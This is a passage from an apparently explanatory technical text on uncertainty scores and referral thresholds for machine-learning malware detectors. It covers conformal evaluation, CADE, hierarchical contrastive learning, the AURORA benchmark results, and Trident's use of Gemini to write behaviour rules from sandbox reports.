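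Barbero and colleagues tested an earlier method, CP-Reject, which uses conformal prediction to decide which verdicts to withhold. On Android applications from later years than the training data, F1 was similar for accepted and rejected verdicts, so the method did not reliably separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. CP-Reject did much better on PDF files collected over five weeks, which changed little in that time.

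A low p-value is still a useful warning. The file either is a rare but ordinary member of its class or comes from a different distribution. Conformal evaluation keeps the original classifier's prediction and treats low credibility as a sign of distribution shift.

Even without any shift, about 10% of harmless files fall below a threshold of 0.10. The company that receives 99,900 harmless files a day would therefore have at least nearly 10,000 referrals a day. A rise in referrals above the usual level suggests a shift, and Barbero and colleagues recommend treating it as a sign that the detector is getting worse.

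### When the p-value only repeats the confidence

The nonconformity measure determines what a p-value can detect, and many measures are computed from the classifier's own output. For a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary, Barbero and colleagues suggest using the negative of the distance from the boundary, so that files near the boundary count as strange. For the tree model used with EMBER, they based the measure on the model's probability.

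A p-value depends only on the order of the scores. If the measure is based on the model's probability, ranking the files within each predicted class by p-value gives the same order as ranking them by confidence, so a confident error gets a high p-value.

The packed malicious file in the earlier logistic example passes any threshold. The packer had no weight in the model, and hiding the imports and strings left the file with a total of −3, the lowest the model can produce. No harmless calibration file can lie further from the boundary on the harmless side, so all of them count as at least as strange as the packed file, which gives it a p-value of 1.

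A measure based on the features, such as the distance from the class average, does not have this problem because it can be large even when the classifier is certain. A buyer should therefore ask which measure a product uses before treating its p-values as independent evidence.

### Calibration without years of computation

A model usually fits its own training files better than new ones, so the calibration scores should come from files that the model did not train on. The original Transcend removes one training file, trains the classifier on the rest, scores the removed file, and repeats this for every file. In the main experiment of Barbero and colleagues, one training run took about ten minutes, and they estimated 1.9 years of processor time for the whole calibration, which is about 100,000 runs. They compared three cheaper designs:

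| Design | How it chooses calibration files | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Original (transductive) | every training file, one at a time | 1.9 years (estimate) |
| Approximate transductive | every training file, in ten batches | 46.1 hours |
| Inductive | one part of the training data, held out once | 11.5 hours |
| Cross-conformal | ten parts in turn, each with its own model | about 36 hours |

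The inductive design is the fastest, but it wastes data and its results depend on which files happen to be held out. The cross-conformal design keeps all ten models and accepts a verdict if more than half of them accept it. The operator can change the required number of votes without recalibrating. Requiring more votes causes more files to be referred, and when all ten were required in the Android test, the system eventually referred every application.

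The original design was computationally feasible on a tenth of the training data from a set of Windows files, but it had no clear advantage there. The average F1 on accepted files over seven months was 0.97 for the original and approximate designs, 0.94 for the inductive design and 1.00 for the cross-conformal design.

Keeping fewer comparison files saves computation, but keeping too few can lead a detector to reject correct verdicts. DroidEvolver, an Android detector that compares each new application with a small buffer of earlier ones, rejected more correct verdicts than it kept. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the buffer did not represent the applications in circulation.

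### Five years of Android applications

Jordaney and colleagues originally tested Transcend by training a detector on the Drebin collection of Android applications and running it on Marvin, a slightly newer collection. Jordaney (2019) reports in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats* that the p-value thresholds filtered out 2,386 malicious and 241 harmless Marvin applications. In another test, the researchers trained a classifier to identify Windows malware families but left the Tracur family out of the training data. The Tracur files all had p-values close to zero, but the classifier gave some of them a probability above 0.5 of belonging to a wrong family.

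Barbero and colleagues object that joining two collections made the shift too easy to spot. They compared the features of training and test malware using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. The divergence was 696.66 in the original Android test but averaged 189.55 in a new test in which the applications changed naturally over time.

The new test used 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious applications from AndroZoo, a public archive, dated 2014 to 2018. The researchers trained and calibrated the linear Drebin detector on the 2014 applications, then ran it on the next 48 months without retraining. They searched for thresholds that gave the highest F1 on accepted calibration files while referring fewer than 15% of them. The table gives the AUT, the average of the monthly F1 scores described earlier:

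| Design | No referral | Accepted verdicts | Referred verdicts | Accepted, using probabilities instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate transductive | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.531 |
| Inductive | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 | 0.388 |
| Cross-conformal | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 | 0.532 |

With the first two designs, F1 on accepted applications stayed above 0.8 for two years. Barbero and colleagues judge that the detector lasted about half as long without referral. Adding a threshold for conformal confidence raised the inductive design's score from 0.762 to 0.887 but made little difference to the others. The detector referred an average of about 26 applications a day, compared with about 20 at a 15% referral rate, and the rate rose each year as the applications changed.

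An F1 of zero in the table means that the detector had missed every malicious application it referred, and referral gave someone a chance to catch them. Barbero and colleagues go too far when they interpret the zeros as meaning that the detector was wrong about every referred application. F1 ignores harmless applications that the detector correctly labels harmless, so it can be zero even if most of the referred applications were of this kind.

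Barbero and colleagues repeated the test on 117,090 Windows files from 2017, training on the first five months. When unfamiliar malware surged in the sixth month, the p-value rule referred more files and avoided extra errors, while the probability rule failed to avoid them. The p-values were calculated from the model's own probabilities, so both rules ranked the files within each class in the same order. The advantage must therefore have come from the choice of thresholds. One likely reason is that p-values spread the calibration files evenly between 0 and 1, while a confident model's probabilities cluster near the two ends, where a random search rarely places thresholds.

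### Distance in a learned space

When each file has thousands of features, most differences between two files are irrelevant, so distances measured directly from the features are much less meaningful. Yang and colleagues' system, CADE, learns a shorter description of each file in which distance is more useful.

CADE uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a file's features into a few numbers, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the features from them. For the Android data, the encoder turns 1,340 features into 7 numbers. CADE adds a contrastive term to the training loss, which moves files of the same class together and files of different classes apart. With the averages over files and pairs left out, the loss is

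‖x − x̂‖² + λ[(1 − y)d² + y · max(0, m − d)²].

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and d is the distance between the compressed versions of two files. The label y is 0 if the two files belong to the same class and 1 otherwise. Two files of different classes add to the contrastive term only while d is less than m, so the term does not push them further apart than that. The constant λ sets the weight of the contrastive term.

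After training, CADE finds the centre of each class i and the median distance d̃ᵢ of its training files from that centre. It also needs to know how much the distances vary, because some classes are more spread out than others. It takes the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median of the differences between each file's distance and d̃ᵢ, multiplied by 1.4826. A new file at distance dᵢ from the centre gets the score

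Aᵢ = |dᵢ − d̃ᵢ| / MADᵢ.

CADE flags a file if its lowest score over all classes exceeds 3.5. Suppose one class has a median distance of 2 and a MAD of 0.5, and another has a median of 3 and a MAD of 1.5. A file that is 4.5 from the first centre and 6 from the second scores 5 for the first class and 2 for the second. CADE accepts it as familiar because a distance of 6 is not unusual for the second class.

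Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a file exactly at the first centre would score 2/0.5 = 4 for that class, as if it were an outlier. A developer should check for this side effect.

### CADE's results on malware and network attacks

Yang and colleagues removed one class from the training data at a time and measured how well CADE picked out its members in the test data. They used 3,317 malicious Android applications from eight families, and 130,702 network flows containing harmless traffic and three kinds of attack. They compared CADE with Transcend and with an ordinary autoencoder that lacked the contrastive term:

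| Method | Android: precision | Android: recall | Android: F1 | Network: precision | Network: recall | Network: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADE | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Transcend | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

Transcend's recall averaged 0.67 over the three network attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.47. A spread that large is possible only if it found nearly all instances of two attacks and almost none of the third.

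Barbero and colleagues consider the comparison unfair to Transcend because CADE's developers used an arbitrary nonconformity measure and left out Transcend's method of setting thresholds. They suggest that CADE's learned distance could serve as a better measure.

CADE's good result on network attacks also depended on its settings. Its average F1 was 0.96 with m at 10, but 0.72 at 5, 0.77 at 15 and 0.98 at 20. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the average F1 to 0.67. A developer preparing for an unknown attack has no examples of it to tune these settings on.

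The security company Blue Hexagon let the researchers test CADE on 20,613 malicious Windows files described by EMBER features. With 10 training families, CADE had an F1 of 0.95 and found at least some files from 153 of 160 new families. With 15, its recall fell from 0.94 to 0.80 and its F1 fell to 0.87, compared with 0.76 for Transcend. Many of the false alarms were new variants of known families, which an analyst might want to see anyway.

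The Android and Windows tests show that CADE can tell a new malware family from known ones. Neither test included harmless programs, so they don't measure a detector's more dangerous mistake, which is confusing new malware with harmless software. New classes also made up a large part of the test data. By the published counts, between 28% and 71% of the test flows belonged to the attack that the researchers had left out of training. Precision would be much lower on a network where new attacks are rare.

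One small test did mix the two classes. A linear SVM trained on the Drebin collection had an F1 of 0.70 on Marvin. Retraining it with labels for 150 Marvin applications selected by CADE raised its F1 to 0.92, compared with 0.74 when Transcend selected the applications. But Barbero and colleagues criticised this pair of collections for making the shift too obvious.

### The pseudo-loss of hierarchical contrastive learning

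Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, tested CADE on collections in which about 90% of the applications were harmless, and it did much worse. Each month they labelled 200 applications and retrained a linear SVM. The SVM missed 14% of later malware in the APIGraph collection when they chose the applications it was least confident about, and 22% when they chose by CADE's distance score. On newer applications from AndroZoo, the figures were 40% and 51%.

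Chen and colleagues trace the problem to CADE's contrastive loss, which pushes two malware families apart just as it pushes malware and harmless software apart. The encoder therefore never learns that different families have something in common. When they trained such an encoder on two malware families and harmless applications, it placed about half of the applications from a third family, admogo, in or near the harmless region.

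Hierarchical contrastive learning (HCC) uses three levels of similarity. Training pulls two malicious files from the same family as close together as possible. It keeps two harmless files, or two malicious files from different families, within a distance m of each other, and it keeps malicious and harmless files at least 2m apart. The resulting encoder placed the admogo applications among the other malware, although it had never trained on that family.

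HCC measures uncertainty by asking how large the training loss would be if the predicted label were correct. This is the pseudo-loss. The detector finds the new file's nearest neighbours among the training files, whose true labels are known, and computes

pseudo-loss = average of max(0, d − m) over neighbours with the predicted label + average of max(0, 2m − d) over neighbours with the other label − λ log(confidence).

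The first two terms are large if the neighbours contradict the predicted label. The third term, weighted by λ, is large if the classifier's prediction is uncertain.

Suppose the detector labels a file harmless and m is 1. If half of the file's neighbours are harmless files at a distance of 1.2 and the other half are malicious files at 0.8, the first term is 0.2 and the second is 1.2. Their total of 1.4, plus the term for the classifier's confidence, marks the file as doubtful. If all the neighbours are harmless and within a distance of 1, both terms are zero. Chen and colleagues show a similar contrast on real applications. An application from the new family umpay lay between the malicious and harmless clusters and had a high pseudo-loss, while two changed versions of the known family fakeinst stayed close to other malware and had low pseudo-losses.

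### Obfuscated files that look familiar

All of these methods compare descriptions of files, and obfuscation changes those descriptions, which sometimes makes a file easier to flag. When Yang and colleagues examined why CADE flagged the banking trojan Tinba as unfamiliar, they found that its differences from the nearest known family included an imported encryption library and section features left by the packer UPX.

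But packing can also move a malicious file closer to harmless ones. It hides the file's suspicious imports and strings, so the file may resemble a small harmless program that never had any, or a packed harmless program from the training data. All of its neighbours are then harmless, as in the second pseudo-loss example. The neighbour terms are zero, and if the classifier is also confident, the score is close to zero. For the same reason, the file's p-value can be high and its distance from the harmless centre ordinary.

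HCC reduces this risk for new malware families only if they still share features with known malware. A packer can remove those features. If encryption gives malicious and harmless files identical features, neither distance nor confidence can separate them.

In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) found that CADE's errors on Android applications from 2022 to 2024 were concentrated at distances typical of the training files, although the method assumes that errors occur far from the class centres.

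A distance score also flags harmless software that is new, as happened with the Roblox launcher's traces on users' machines. If a company's software supplier adopts an unfamiliar packer, referrals could surge without any attack.

The tests of Transcendent, CADE and HCC did not compare packed and unpacked copies of the same programs, so they do not show how often obfuscated malware gets an ordinary score. A developer can measure this by repeating the left-out packer test and recording the p-value or distance of every malicious file the detector misses. If most of the missed files have ordinary scores, lowering the threshold for "unfamiliar" will mainly add harmless files to the queue, so the detector needs features that the packer does not hide, such as behavioural traces.

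## Checking the uncertainty score and setting the referral threshold

An uncertainty score is useful only if it ranks wrong verdicts as more doubtful than right ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared real classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all its correct verdicts before any wrong ones. They traced the shortfall to noise in the data, the limits of the model, small samples, errors in the ranking, and further losses from implementation or distribution shift. Recalibrating confidence, for example by temperature scaling, did little to close the gap because it rarely changed the ranking. A buyer therefore needs a measure of ranking quality as well as the calibration error.

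### Selective risk, coverage and the area between two curves

Coverage is the share of verdicts that the organisation accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts. If a detector judges 1,000 files and the organisation accepts 900 of the verdicts, 18 of which are wrong, coverage is 90% and selective risk is 2%.

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage, from accepting only the most confident verdict to accepting every verdict. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots one for a network that recognises 100 kinds of object. The network was wrong on about 29% of all test images, but on only about 6% of the half it was most confident about.

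The area under this curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all possible coverages. Even a perfect ranking has an area above zero, because at full coverage the organisation accepts every error. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the area for the ideal ranking, which puts every wrong verdict last. The result is the excess area, or E-AURC:

E-AURC = (1/n) Σ eⱼ/j − (the same sum for the ideal ranking), summed over j from 1 to n,

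where n is the number of files and eⱼ is the number of wrong verdicts among the j most confident. It is 0 for a perfect ranking, and higher values are worse.

Suppose a detector judges ten files and gets two wrong. Two uncertainty scores, A and B, rank the same ten verdicts differently:

| Verdicts accepted | Last one added, score A | Risk, score A | Last one added, score B | Risk, score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
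| 1 | right | 0 | right | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0 | wrong | 0.500 |
| 3 | right | 0 | right | 0.333 |
| 4 | right | 0 | right | 0.250 |
| 5 | right | 0 | right | 0.200 |
| 6 | right | 0 | right | 0.167 |
| 7 | right | 0 | right | 0.143 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.125 | right | 0.125 |
| 9 | right | 0.111 | wrong | 0.222 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.200 | right | 0.200 |
| Average (AURC) | | 0.044 | | 0.214 |

The ideal ranking has its errors in ninth and tenth place, so its AURC is (1/9 + 2/10)/10 = 0.031. The E-AURC is 0.013 for score A and 0.183 for score B. If the organisation ranked the files at random, the expected risk would be 0.2 at every coverage and the E-AURC would be 0.169, so score B is worse than random ranking.

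The error in second place contributes 0.193 of score B's 0.214, and the error in ninth place contributes only 0.021. A confident error counts for more because it stays among the accepted verdicts even when the cut-off is strict, which makes E-AURC a suitable measure for silent failures. Another common measure, the failure AUROC, is the probability that a wrong verdict gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. For score B it is 0.5, the same as for a random ranking, so it does not show that one of the errors is among the most confident verdicts.

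E-AURC also depends on the classifier's error rate, r. Under Geifman and colleagues' approximation of the ideal area, a random ranking has an E-AURC of about −(1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is 0.077 at an error rate of 8% and 0.020 at 2%. So a more accurate detector can have a lower E-AURC even if its uncertainty score is useless, and a buyer should compare each detector's E-AURC with that of a random ranking at the same error rate.

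The average also includes coverages that no organisation would choose. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the AURC as the expected risk if the coverage were picked at random. A company that can examine 80 of its 20,000 daily files accepts 99.6% of verdicts, so only the high-coverage end of the curve is relevant to it. The company should also count how many errors are among the 80 files it examines.

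### AURORA: ten Android detectors over 30 months

Herzog and colleagues used these measures in AURORA, a framework for testing whether uncertainty scores stay reliable as malware changes. The October 2026 version covers ten Android classifiers and four configurations of Transcendent, which use p-values from conformal evaluation. The main dataset, Hypercube, contains 224,965 applications from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious.

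The researchers trained each detector on the 67,953 applications from 2021 and then ran it month by month. After each month, they provided labels for the 50, 100, 200 or 400 applications the detector was least sure about and updated it. They used the first half of 2022 to set thresholds and reported results for the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024, averaged over five random seeds.

They simulated referral separately, with a monthly quota equal to the labelling budget. The table gives the results for a budget of 400. E-AURC is multiplied by 100, as in the paper. "Errors captured" is the share of a month's wrong verdicts that were among that month's 400 most doubtful verdicts. Random selection would capture 11.7%. The last two columns are in percentage points.

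| Detector and score | F1 | E-AURC | Errors captured | Change in F1 on accepted files | Change in F1 per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5% | 5.41 | 30.6% | +0.1 | −0.93 |
| RAMDA | 41.5% | 6.15 | 30.1% | −7.3 | −0.89 |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 39.1% | 7.12 | 17.2% | +4.1 | −1.04 |
| HCC, probability | 39.1% | 5.36 | 27.4% | −13.3 | −1.04 |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5% | 4.53 | 30.3% | −7.4 | −1.23 |
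| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 8.20 | 18.0% | +4.2 | −0.81 |
| CADE, probability | 38.3% | 7.04 | 21.4% | −35.5 | −0.81 |
| TIF | 38.3% | 5.68 | 27.5% | −18.1 | −1.20 |
| Random forest | 37.8% | 4.99 | 29.6% | −13.0 | −0.82 |
| Drebin | 30.4% | 5.18 | 29.7% | −7.3 | −1.32 |
| MalCertain | 29.7% | 6.35 | 28.4% | −5.0 | −1.33 |
| SecSVM | 26.8% | 5.61 | 27.4% | −4.3 | −1.61 |
| Transcendent, cross-conformal, DeepDrebin | 38.4% | 4.70 | 26.7% | +7.0 | −1.33 |
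| Transcendent, inductive, DeepDrebin | 37.7% | 4.87 | 25.3% | +6.4 | −1.23 |
| Transcendent, cross-conformal, Drebin | 32.2% | 5.17 | 27.2% | +6.1 | −1.33 |
| Transcendent, inductive, Drebin | 31.5% | 5.24 | 27.2% | +6.0 | −1.34 |

The method with the highest F1 never had the most reliable ranking. DRMD, which uses reinforcement learning, had the highest F1 at all four budgets, from 33.1% with 50 labels a month to 43.5% with 400. DeepDrebin or the cross-conformal version built on it always had the lowest E-AURC, meaning the most reliable ranking.

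None of the rankings was good. At the typical error rate of 8.1%, a random ranking would have an E-AURC of about 7.8, and a perfect one would have 0. DeepDrebin's 4.53 is roughly 40% below the random value, while CADE's distance score appears to be slightly worse than random. For every score, the 400 most doubtful verdicts contained less than a third of all the errors.

### Errors among familiar-looking files

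The risk-coverage curve shows that CADE's distance score failed badly on familiar-looking files. Among the 1% of applications with the most ordinary distances, the detector was wrong on 16.8%, about twice the typical error rate. Selective risk stayed above 8.1% until coverage reached about 35%. Lowering the cut-off to refer more files would have left these errors among the accepted verdicts until the organisation referred most of its files.

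DRMD had a narrower version of the problem. It was wrong on 13.0% of its most confident 1% of verdicts but only 5.5% of its most confident 10%, so such errors can be hard to see in an average. DRMD also captured the largest share of errors among its 400 most doubtful verdicts.

Training may contribute to errors among the most confident verdicts. Geifman and colleagues tested versions of an image classifier saved during training. The ranking of the most confident images was best partway through training and among the worst at the end, while the ranking of the least confident images kept improving. A developer could use an earlier version to score the confident verdicts, but would have to test whether this works on malware.

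### Why referral can lower F1

Referral lowered F1 on the accepted files for nine of the sixteen combinations of detector and score with a budget of 400, and for ten with the smaller budgets. It raised F1 at every budget for all four Transcendent configurations, HCC with its pseudo-loss, and CADE with its distance score.

Referring a correct detection lowers F1, but referring a harmless file that the detector correctly passed doesn't change F1, because the score ignores such files. Suppose a detector catches 40 of 100 malicious files and raises 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.50. If it then refers 20 correct detections, 5 false alarms and 5 misses, the accepted verdicts include 20 correct detections, 15 false alarms and 55 misses, and F1 falls to 0.36.

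The organisation is still better off. If its analysts judge all 30 files correctly, it catches 45 malicious files, with 15 false alarms and 55 misses, for an F1 of 0.56. Herzog and colleagues caution that F1 on accepted files does not estimate the combined performance of the detector and its analysts. A fall in F1 on accepted files means the referral rule withholds detections faster than it removes errors. This matters most if referred malware can run while it waits for an analyst.

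The two versions of HCC give every file the same verdict, so comparing them shows how much depends on the uncertainty score. The probability score ranked errors better, with an E-AURC of 5.36 against 7.12 for the pseudo-loss, but its F1 on the accepted files was 25.8%, against 43.2%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the pseudo-loss also referred more files (16.2% of arrivals against 10.2%). A likely reason for Transcendent's gains is that it calculates p-values separately for each predicted class. The files with the lowest p-values then include many judged "harmless", and referring those cannot remove a detection.

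CADE's loss of 35.5 points with the probability score is partly an artefact of tied scores. The threshold could not separate the many applications that tied, and in some months it referred nearly every application.

### Decline over time and on other datasets

Every method's F1 fell on Hypercube, by 0.81 to 1.61 points a month with 400 labels and by 1.01 to 1.58 points a month with fewer labels. Each rate is the median slope over all pairs of months, so a single bad month doesn't distort it. At its rate of 1.23 points a month, DeepDrebin would lose about 36 points between the first month and the last, even with monthly updates.

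The rankings also got worse over time, with the failure AUROC falling for 13 of the 16 combinations. DeepDrebin's fell from 0.72 in the first six months to 0.65 in the last six, and the AUROC for HCC's pseudo-loss fell from 0.62 to 0.48, slightly worse than a random ranking. An uncertainty score that passes a test at purchase therefore needs regular retesting.

Herzog and colleagues also ran five of the methods on three older Android datasets, where the results were better. F1 declined little or not at all on two and mostly rose on the third, AndroZoo. DeepDrebin and all four Transcendent configurations gained from referral on all three datasets. On two of the three, the method with the best F1 usually had the best ranking as well, so the conflict between detection and ranking on Hypercube does not occur on every dataset. However, the uncertainty score can get worse even when F1 does not.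 On AndroZoo, with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month while its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

AURORA tests natural drift without isolating obfuscation, and it covers only Android applications described by one set of features. A developer can calculate the same figures for packing from the verdicts, uncertainty scores and true labels in a left-out packer test.

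### Setting the threshold with labelled files

Barbero and colleagues set Transcendent's two thresholds, one for each class, by searching for the pair that gives the highest F1 on the calibration files the detector accepts, provided that it refers less than a set share of all calibration files. A program tries random pairs and keeps the best one within that limit. In one test, 10,000 random pairs gave about the same F1 as a systematic search of 1.3 million.

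The cap on referrals must depend on how many files the organisation can review. With the 15% cap that Barbero and colleagues used, a company that handles 20,000 files a day could refer up to 3,000 of them.

The developer can also do the reverse and minimise referrals while keeping F1 on accepted files above a set level. With that level at 0.8, referrals stayed below 10% over the test years, but F1 fell below 0.8 as the applications changed. Neither version can hold both F1 and the referral rate steady under shift, so the developer has to decide which one may get worse.

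This method's main advantage is that it uses evidence about which verdicts were wrong. It can also treat the two kinds of verdict differently. A verdict of "malicious" already raises an alert, so a company worried about silent failures may want to examine mostly files labelled harmless. In that case F1 is a poor target, and the developer could instead maximise the number of missed malicious files among the referrals.

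The disadvantage is that the labels must be representative. Files from a new packer are not in the calibration set, and labels for recent files arrive late. Herzog and colleagues add that an organisation which labels only its most doubtful files cannot use them to estimate the error rate on the rest. A low cap on referrals makes the shortage worse. If only 0.4% of files can be referred, a calibration set of 10,000 contains only 40 referrals from which to judge a threshold.

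### Setting the threshold from recent scores

AURORA's method needs no labels. The operator chooses a monthly referral quota and takes the uncertainty scores from the previous six months. For a quota of 400, the threshold is the 2,400th highest of those scores, which would have produced an average of 400 referrals a month. The threshold stays fixed for the coming month. The operator then drops the oldest month, adds the newest and recalculates it.

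Herzog and colleagues compared this rolling window with a threshold that never changes and one fitted to all earlier months:

| Threshold | Average referrals a month (target 400) | Typical deviation from the quota | Average change in F1 on accepted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 301 | 257 | −2.3 points |
| All earlier months | 329 | 205 | −3.4 points |
| Last six months | 417 | 148 | −4.8 points |

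The rolling window came closest to the quota, but it still typically missed by 148, more than a third of the quota. The quota was hard to meet partly because monthly arrivals fell from about 5,600 to 1,700, so a fixed threshold tended to refer fewer files even if the scores had not changed. HCC's pseudo-loss scores, by contrast, rose so much that the fixed threshold referred 1,159 applications a month, 38% of the total. The rolling window cut that to 570, but the gain in F1 on accepted files also shrank from 14.6 points to 4.1, because most of the original gain had come from the extra referrals.

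This method suits an organisation whose main constraint is staff time, since it can update the threshold as often as it likes. However, it does not show whether the referred verdicts are wrong. It also makes a rise in referrals a less reliable warning, because a rolling quota gradually brings the number back down whether or not the detector has recovered. An operator using a rolling quota should therefore record the threshold, because a steady rise in the threshold means that files are becoming more doubtful.

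A security team can combine the methods by using labelled files, including some from left-out packers, to choose a score and decide how to divide examinations between the two kinds of verdict. It can then use recent unlabelled scores to set the cut-offs so that the number of files referred matches what the available staff can examine.

### What 80 examinations a day can find

Suppose a company receives 20,000 files a day, its detector labels 40 malicious ones harmless, and its analysts can examine 80 files a day. Barbero and colleagues give 80 as the labelling capacity of an average company, citing *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015). Miller and colleagues used 80 reviews a day in an experiment with simulated reviewers, where more reviews brought little further benefit. The figure is convenient for an example,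 but each company has to measure its own capacity.

If the analysts pick files at random, they find 80 × 40/20,000 = 0.16 missed files a day, or about one every six days. If an uncertainty score puts half of the misses in its top 80, they find 20 a day. The other 60 files they examine are not misses, and 20 malicious files still get through.

Finding half of the misses in 0.4% of the files is 125 times better than chance, and AURORA gives no reason to expect it. When the detectors in that study could refer only about 1.5% of applications, the best score captured 7.2% of the errors, about five times as many as random selection. At five times chance, the company's analysts would find 0.8 misses a day. The comparison is rough because AURORA also counts false alarms as errors, and because around 8% of its verdicts were wrong, so even a perfect score could have been only about 12 times better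 than chance. A buyer should still ask for evidence before assuming that a score can find 20 misses a day.

The result gets worse if many harmless files shift as well. Say that a software supplier adopts an unfamiliar packer, and some of its harmless files now score above the old cut-off. The table assumes that their scores are spread like those of the original 80, so that examining any 80 of the referred files amounts to a random draw from them:

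| Harmless files newly above the cut-off | Files referred a day | Misses found in 80 examinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 200 | 280 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,080 | 1.5 |
| 4,000 | 4,080 | 0.4 |

The last row is plausible. It corresponds to about a fifth of all files, and in the tests by Kaya and colleagues, even the milder referral setting rejected 20.5% of harmless traces from users' machines. If the shifted files all score higher than the missed malware, the analysts find none of that malware, which is worse than picking files at random.

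With 1,000 shifted files and a fixed threshold, the queue grows by 1,000 files a day, and employees wait for harmless programs. A six-month rolling quota reduces the load slowly. On the same assumptions, referrals would be 1,080 a day in the first month, about 350 in the second and 210 in the third, and would not return to 80 until the seventh. By then the analysts could keep up, but they would still find only 1.5 misses a day.

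The company could limit how many places one group of similar files can take. If files with the new packer's marks get at most 20 of the 80 places, the other 60 go to 60 of the original 80 doubtful files, and the analysts find about 15 misses among them. But if malware authors adopt the same packer, the limit could keep analysts from examining their files.

A left-out packer test can show which of these situations to expect. Using a large sample of the company's ordinary files, the tester finds the cut-off that 0.4% of them exceed (80 in 20,000). The share of missed malware from the left-out packer that exceeds this cut-off estimates how many misses the analysts could find, as long as harmless files do not take up their review capacity. The share of harmless files from the same packer that exceeds it indicates how much extra work the analysts would have if a supplier adopted that packer. A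 measured share of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points if the test includes only 40 missed files, and about 5 points if it includes 400.

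## Examining referred files and retraining the detector

Referring a file is worthwhile only if the next examination uses evidence the detector lacked. A larger model that uses the same static features of a packed file would add little. Organisations therefore try other kinds of evidence, starting with whatever takes the least work, and stop once they have a reliable verdict.

### From referral to verdict

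In the opening example of the e-mail attachment, the company first holds the file so that it can't run. This gives staff time to check the publisher's signature, ask the sender, or scan the file again once antivirus products have updated. But an employee is waiting for a program that is probably harmless, and long delays push people to bypass the system. If the company instead lets referred files run during the review, a correct verdict may come too late to prevent damage.

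The next step is to unpack the file. For a common packer such as UPX, a tool can restore the original program in seconds, including its imports, strings and code. The static detector can then judge the kind of file it was trained on. In the earlier logistic example, this would raise the probability of malice from 0.047 to 0.953. Automatic tools fail on custom packers they do not recognise. They can also produce a damaged file, such as one with a broken import table, which differs from the training files in a new way.

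A sandbox can examine a packed program even when the packer is unknown, because the program unpacks itself when it runs. The sandbox report lists the processes the program starts, the files and settings it changes, and the connections it makes. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites run times of five minutes or more per file. At five minutes each, 80 referred files would occupy one sandbox for under seven hours, but all 20,000 of the example company's daily files would need about 70 sandboxes running day and night. Some malware stays inactive in a sandbox and some programs crash, so an almost empty report should count as "no result", and the file should go on to the next step.

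Inspecting memory can recover content hidden in the stored file. While the program runs, the sandbox saves a copy of its memory, and a tool searches the copy for unpacked code, readable text and network addresses. One well-timed copy is enough for packers up to Type IV, but Types V and VI require combining many copies. The method fails if the malware stops before it unpacks itself.

The remaining files go to an analyst, who can read the restored code and weigh it against the circumstances, such as whether the sender normally distributes software. This step takes the most skilled labour, and the number of analysts limits how many files the company can refer. Analysts also make mistakes and sometimes can't reach a conclusion. They should be able to record "undetermined", since a forced guess would later enter the training data as a fact. If they also record the packer and the evidence that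 settled each case, the developer can see which packers the detector handles badly.

### Trident: language models and sandbox reports

Sandbox reports are long and irregular, so they have been hard to use in ordinary classifiers. Saul and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, to read them. They downloaded VirusTotal reports for 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless files in BODMAS and removed all fields based on static analysis. They used the first month for training and the next twelve for testing.

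Gemini alone flagged too many harmless files. On 500 malicious and 500 harmless reports, it caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless files. It labelled one signed, harmless program malicious partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. When the researchers turned that behaviour into a rule, the rule matched 158 of the 7,006 harmless training files, so the behaviour was weak evidence that a file was malicious.

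This suggested a better use for the model:

1. Gemini reads the report of each of the 4,307 malicious training files and writes rules that describe its suspicious behaviour. This produced 13,998 rules.
2. A program discards any rule that matches a harmless training file, misses the file it came from, or fails to run properly. This left 8,648 rules.
3. The program groups rules with similar names, so that many versions of one rule do not count as separate evidence.
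4. A new file that matches no rule gets the label "harmless", and one that matches more than six groups gets "malicious". Gemini judges the rest from their reports.

Trident adds a static detector, which is a tree model trained on EMBER features, and takes a majority vote among this detector, the rules and Gemini. It consults Gemini only when the other two disagree. A separate formula breaks ties and decided 1.2% of cases.

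| Detector | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Static detector, trained once | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Static detector, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Behaviour rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Rules, with Gemini for unclear cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

On 20,000 harmless files a day, Trident would raise about 6 false alarms, the static detector about 20, and Gemini alone about 1,760.

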